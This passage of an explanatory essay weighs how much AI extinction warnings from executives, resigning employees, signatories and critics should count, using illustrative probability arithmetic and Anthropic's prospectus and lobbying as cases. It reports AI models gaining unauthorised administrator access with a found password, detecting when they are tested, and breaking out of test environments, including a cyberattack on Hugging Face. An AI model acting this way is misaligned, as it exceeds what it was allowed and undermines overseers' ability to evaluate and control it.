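But Tucker's test applies to people who agree on the same claim, and these people agreed on a demand. The statement's introduction mentions extinction alongside economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. Bannon has attacked AI as a threat to workers and as part of a project to transform human nature, while Hinton fears that machines will take control. Both can want a prohibition while disagreeing about almost everything that would happen without one, much as the delegates at the Cairo population conference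 could endorse one document despite their disagreements.

Most signatories are not AI experts either, which limits what their support adds to a forecast. Suppose a politician who cares about jobs and dignity would sign with a probability of 60% if superintelligence threatened extinction, and 55% if it did not. Her signature would multiply the odds of the threat being real by only 1.09. Ten such signatures, even if entirely independent, would multiply them by about 2.4, which is little more than a single expert's endorsement added in the ten-expert example. (The percentages are illustrative.)

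A campaign group also has good reason to seek famous supporters in every political camp, and it will probably find some even if few people in each camp agree. The list therefore shows that support for a prohibition exists across American politics, but not how common it is. The polls are better evidence of that, and they point to a milder view. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

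The case for a policy can be stronger when people support it for different reasons. If some people want advanced AI tested because they fear unemployment, others because they fear Chinese power, and others because they fear extinction, there is still a case for testing even if one of those fears turns out to be groundless. But these different reasons don't make a forecast of extinction more reliable, because a person's fear of unemployment is not evidence that AI will kill anyone.

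The statement also assumes that somebody can recognise a broad scientific consensus on safety when one exists, but it does not specify whose agreement would count. If most of the scientists who declared superintelligence safe worked for the companies building it, many signatories would presumably reject their agreement, however large the majority.

### Would a skew among specialists matter?

How much a political skew matters depends on the question. To find out whether an AI system will resist a command to shut down, researchers can run a test, publish the records and let others repeat it. Progressives and conservatives would read the same records, with little room to reach the answer their party might prefer. Politics could still affect which systems researchers test and which behaviour they count as resistance.

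Politics has far more room to influence a decision about whether to slow AI down. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% may disagree because one worries about economic stagnation or a Chinese lead and the other about reckless companies. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Almost none of them were conservative, so a government should not treat their agreement as a purely technical finding. It should find out how widely their view is shared by people who accept the same forecast but have different values. Earlier studies of academics also found some signs that ideology affects how researchers judge and design studies, which gives more reason for caution on subjects like this.

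A forecast of catastrophe is harder to classify because it is partly a forecast about politics. Two researchers might agree that there is a 50% chance of someone building a dangerously capable system this century, and a 20% chance that its developers would fail to control it. One trusts governments, courts and competitors to contain the damage, and puts the chance that they would fail at 20%. The other expects companies to evade every rule, and puts it at 80%. The first arrives at a 2% chance of catastrophe and the second at 8%, although they agree about the technology. A field with few conservatives or libertarians might overestimate what regulation can achieve, or overlook ways insurers and customers would punish careless companies.

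Left-wing politics is a weak explanation of why safety researchers worry about extinction from AI. Effective altruists and alignment researchers were already worried in 2023, when American liberals in general were no more concerned about it than conservatives were. If leaning left were enough to cause the worry, liberals in general should have been more concerned too. The forums, friendships and jobs that these specialists share are a more plausible source of shared bias. This argument is weaker for people who joined the field recently, since worry about extinction has now become more common on the left.

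Survey organisers could measure the effect of politics directly by asking specialists for their politics and for separate estimates of how likely it is that someone will build a dangerous system, that its developers could control it, and that institutions would contain the damage. If left and right disagreed only about the institutions, a panel advising governments on regulation would need political balance, but a technical panel would not.

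## Do AI companies' warnings count for more or less because of their interests?

Drug studies funded by a company tend to favour its product, so careful readers discount them. Some AI companies, by contrast, tell the public that the technology they are building might kill everyone. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some people trust such a warning more because it could hurt the company, while others dismiss it as advertising.

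### What the law makes of damaging admissions

American courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a lawyer offers as proof of what it asserts. They make an exception for a statement against interest if the speaker cannot testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. New Jersey Courts quote the federal rule's reasoning that people do not say damaging things about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

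Judges apply the exception narrowly. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted to carrying it but said it belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that each remark must be against the speaker's interest on its own. Admitting to the crime was against his interest, but blaming another man might have earned him a lighter sentence. Similarly, if an executive says that AI could kill everyone and that rival companies are careless, the first claim may hurt her company, but the second helps it.

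The rule is also mainly about sincerity. Someone who admits to owing money usually knows whether he owes it, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. An employee who gives up a fortune to warn of one has shown that she believes her warning, but listeners still need a reason to think she is a good judge of the risk.

### Cheap warnings and costly ones

How much a warning shows depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were not real. Suppose an executive would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. Her warning favours danger by only 1.25 to 1. An employee who would have to give up equity, meaning shares in the company, might warn with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. His warning favours danger by 10 to 1, even though he is much less likely than the executive to give one. A listener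 who began at 5% would move to about 6% after hearing the executive and about 34% after hearing the employee. (All these probabilities are illustrative.)

The 10 to 1 figure applies to an employee whom the listener picked in advance, but people hear about the employees who resign and not about those who stay. Suppose 100 employees each decide independently, with the same probabilities as before. About ten should resign if the danger is real, and about one if it is not. Four resignations would then be almost neutral evidence. Two would favour safety by about 114 to 1, because so many employees chose not to resign.

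No real company works like this. Employees influence one another, and many who see a danger stay because they think they can reduce it from inside. But a listener still needs to know roughly how many people could have warned of the danger and what they would have lost by doing so.

### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. Vinsel complained that many critics turn the promises in a start-up's press release into nightmares without first checking whether the product works. For example, critics who claim that social media companies can control people's minds are repeating what those companies would like advertisers to believe. Vinsel also borrowed David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared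 with the ones people actually face.

Vinsel was writing about critics, particularly academics and journalists, not companies that criticise themselves. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the idea to AI in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict extinction both believe that enormously powerful machines are coming. They say warnings of extinction help sell AI and distract from exploited workers, biased automated decisions and the growing power of a few companies.

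According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), critics also accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using warnings to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that small rivals cannot.

This objection is strongest when the product is weak, and it was easier to argue that AI was weak in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved a famous open problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A company that calls such a system powerful is describing it accurately, though it may still be exaggerating when it warns of extinction.

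According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology, Vinsel added in 2024 that academics who condemn present injustices often study fashionable technologies that hardly anyone uses yet and that harm nobody. That complaint no longer applies to AI in general, because so many people use it, but it still applies to research on machines far more capable than any that exist.

### Did the warnings come before the products?

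People warned of the danger from AI before there were chatbots to sell, so companies did not invent it to sell them. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when he worked at Google.

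These dates are good evidence against the crudest version of the objection. But a warning can also help a new company raise money and hire staff before it has a product. OpenAI recruited people by promising to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that Anthropic's seven founders then left OpenAI to build a company that more clearly put safety first. Some of the best researchers in the field were worried about AI, and a company that shared their worry had an advantage in hiring them.

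### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other academics.

Signing the statement did not commit the executives to any action, such as delaying a product, publishing a test or supporting a law. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a US Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI systems, and critics saw this as a market leader asking for a barrier against competitors. The executives' signatures are therefore close to the example above of a warning that requires little sacrifice.

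Professors with no AI company had less to gain than the executives did. An outsider judging how much the statement shows should consider the two groups' signatures separately, because the charge of advertising applies only to people with something to sell. The professors' signatures also show more clearly that the worry did not come only from companies, though some of these professors had received safety grants or advised the companies.

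### What people gave up to speak

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton was 75 and could have retired anyway, so leaving was probably a small sacrifice. His warning is valuable because he knew the subject and had nothing to sell, rather than because of what he gave up.

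Daniel Kokotajlo's case is closer to the legal model. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. TIME reports that he risked losing about $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage the company. He estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, writes that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the clause on cancelling equity. The company then said it would not cancel equity in future.

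The threat may therefore never have cost Kokotajlo anything, but what matters is that he expected to lose most of what he owned when he refused. The agreement also makes other people's silence less informative. Someone who left OpenAI in 2023 and said nothing about safety may have had no worries, or may have stayed quiet to keep a few million dollars.

People who leave can also gain. TIME credits Kokotajlo with fuelling a wide debate about AI safety, and he later led a forecasting group whose scenario, *AI 2027*, was widely read. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also left that May and raised $1 billion for his own company within four months. Resigning is hardly a sacrifice if it leads to a better job, though nobody can be sure that it will when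 they resign.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation.

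Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so someone could suspect him of hurting a rival to help his investment. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, saying its staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Axios also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His resignation is strong evidence that he believes this, and weaker evidence that it will happen.

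Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for those of Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since opposition to data centres had made Americans more receptive. Once a claim starts to spread, people also repeat it because others do. A listener should not give Coxon a hundred times as much weight as Sharma just because his audience was that much larger.

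Two employees who stayed at Anthropic then supported him. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but stressed that current models posed little risk. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

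Hubinger risks little by giving his percentage at a company whose chief executive has given a range of 10% to 25%. But a company that markets itself as the safe choice does not benefit when its head of alignment admits, shortly before it sells shares, that there is no plan. Under the *Williamson* rule, a listener should give more weight to that admission than to the percentage.

Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Axios' reporters talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened too. If the warnings were mainly advertising, people would probably sound more alarmed in public than in private. This evidence is second-hand, and people can also exaggerate their fear to impress colleagues, but it counts against the view that most of these people are pretending.

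AI company staff who warn about AI are not independent witnesses, because they work together, read the same internal results and may have learned to worry from one another. The July 2026 letter in which staff of the leading AI companies asked for tools to slow development had more than 1,100 signatures by Lichtenberg's count, and over 1,300 according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The number of signatures shows that the worry is common among people who see unreleased systems, but it should count for much less than a thousand separate opinions.

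### A warning in a prospectus

After Coxon resigned, the investor Azeem Azhar said that an honest Anthropic would have to mention the danger in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares. He suggested this as the best test of whether the company believed its own warnings.

Anthropic's S-1 filing lists human extinction among its risk factors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages, and reports that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk even "within our organization". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

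Azhar's test is easy to pass. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic's leaders had already talked about extinction for years, so leaving that risk out would have exposed the company to lawsuits. It would have included the warning whether or not the danger was real, so under Goldman's rule the warning is almost worthless as evidence.

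A company's admissions count for more when they are specific. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The disclosure could easily put off businesses that might buy Claude, and the organisations involved could contradict it if it were false.

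The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the prospectus understates the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he finds only brief mentions of existential risk and says that Anthropic tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), who considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, noticed something similar on television. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he describes an interview in which Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

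Both men wanted Anthropic to say more, so they had reason to notice any evasion. But if they are right, the company played down the danger in front of investors and a large television audience. That counts against the claim that Anthropic uses warnings of extinction to attract capital, and fits better with the idea that the warnings attract worried researchers but embarrass the company with other audiences.

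In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. They closed 17% higher on the first day, which valued the company at $1.75 trillion. The warning evidently did not deter investors, so it may have cost Anthropic little. But the share price does not show that investors dismissed the danger, because someone who fears extinction cannot escape it by buying another company's shares instead.

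### If they believe it, why do they keep building?

Many people find the warnings hard to take seriously because the companies that give them keep developing the technology. Marks attributes this to commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would develop it first. Soares reports that company leaders give the same excuse, saying they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others would.

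An executive's decision to keep building AI is also evidence about the danger. Suppose the executive in the earlier example would keep building with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it is not, whether or not she warns. Her decision to keep building then favours the view that the danger is not real by about 1.3 to 1, which cancels the evidence from her warning. Someone who hears an executive warn of extinction and sees her order another data centre may reasonably keep their original estimate of the danger.

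This argument is weaker if the excuse is sincere, because a frightened executive might build just as fast as a calm one. But the excuse is convenient for someone who could become very rich by believing it. Altman is a partial exception, since Fortune (2026) reports that he owned no equity in OpenAI and earned $76,001 there in 2024. However, he has large investments in other companies and may care more about power or reputation than another billion dollars.

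### What have the companies lobbied for?

A company's lobbying shows its priorities better than its public statements do, because laws can cost it money. If a company believes its warnings, it should want strict rules that bind it as well as others. If it wants to keep out competitors, it should want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If it has ordinary commercial interests, it should want weak rules.

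OpenAI's record looks mostly like that of an ordinary company. In 2022 it lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic first asked for a weaker version of that bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans.

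In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and "imminent" danger of killing or badly hurting over 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but AI companies could pay those evaluators. The bill would also override some state laws.

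Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and arguably made dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs replying that the draft put months-old public proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like. Anthropic then promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

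The word "imminent" matters most here. Amodei and his colleagues say they fear a loss of control that could arrive quickly and with little warning, and a government that had to wait until the danger was imminent might act too late. Critics are right that this requirement is hard to reconcile with the company's public warnings. But the draft also doesn't fit the theory that companies exaggerate danger to obtain burdensome rules. It looks more like the work of a company that may well believe in the danger and still doesn't want officials to be able to stop its products.

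The Center for AI Safety made a similar complaint the day before the shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" while it weakens its safety pledges and lobbies for "self-serving regulation". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of the Center's charges, that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous.

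The signatories include Soares, but also the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of AI extinction are overblown, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. People this different are unlikely to share a bias about the danger, but they agree only about a company's conduct, which isn't evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. Some also have commercial interests. Verdon runs a company that designs AI hardware, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded the rival AI company xAI.

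### Who gains if people stop worrying?

The companies and investors that oppose regulation have at least as much money at stake, and their interest more clearly favors the position they take. Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. It has lobbied against American limits on exporting those chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused Amodei of thinking that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang may be right about Amodei, but he would have a business reason to make the accusation even if he were wrong.

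In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, were among the main backers of Leading the Future. This political fund began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. OpenAI's leaders have signed a warning about extinction from AI, yet Brockman is helping to fund the election of politicians who would do less about that risk. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

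The standard that makes an executive's warning weak evidence also makes her reassurance weak. If an investor would call the danger exaggerated with probability 0.9 when it is and 0.8 when it is not, hearing him say so should raise the odds that it is exaggerated by a factor of only 1.125. Reassurance from someone who would profit from a slowdown would count for more, as would a warning from Nvidia.

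Yann LeCun's views stayed much the same when his interests changed. For years he worked for Meta, which gained from light regulation. He then left to start a company that is building an alternative to language models, so he now gains if investors think language models are a dead end. Since his views predate the company, his interest in it is a poor explanation for them.

### The few donors behind safety research

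Researchers who warn about AI catastrophe also need money. Much of their field's charitable funding has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large donor. A researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible would have trouble getting another grant from donors who give because they think the danger is large.

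Some of these donors have also invested in the companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of it goes to safety work, many of the researchers who ought to criticise the company may come to depend on its share price for funding.

Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection also applies here. If a donor funds researchers who already worry about AI risk, those researchers publish more and train more students, and after ten years worry appears more common in the field than it would have been. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. It cannot explain the concern of Hinton, who did not need a grant, or of most of the machine-learning researchers who told AI Impacts that they saw some chance of extinction.

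Scholars of present AI harms compete with safety researchers for grants, jobs and legislators' attention. They gain if the public regards extinction as a distraction, and safety researchers gain if the public takes it seriously. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and so does Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The money at stake for them is tiny beside Anthropic's $1.75 trillion, but an academic can care as much about winning an argument as an executive does about shares.

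### A bad motive does not make a claim false

Suppose the critics are entirely right, and AI executives would have warned of extinction however safe their technology was. Their warnings would then be evidence of neither danger nor safety, and a listener who ignored them would be left with her earlier estimate of the risk. An AI catastrophe could still happen after AI companies had warned of one, just as smoking caused cancer while tobacco companies were reassuring smokers.

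People who point out a company's motives often skip this step. Bender and Hanna say that warnings help to sell AI. Even if that is true, it is only a reason to look for better evidence than the warnings. To show that the danger is negligible, they also need their separate argument that the technology cannot do what its makers expect, and that argument has become harder to defend as AI has improved.

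People who gave something up to warn us are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong. Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his family's wealth, which makes it very unlikely that he was advertising, but his forecast could still be badly off. Employees who resign are most informative when they report something they saw. Coxon, for example, told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work, and other people can check that claim without trusting him.

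Some evidence depends little on anyone's motives. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and one incident included a cyberattack on the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. A developer might exaggerate such an incident to make its model sound powerful, or play it down to protect its reputation. Hugging Face has no obvious reason to do either for the developer, and it has its own records of what happened.
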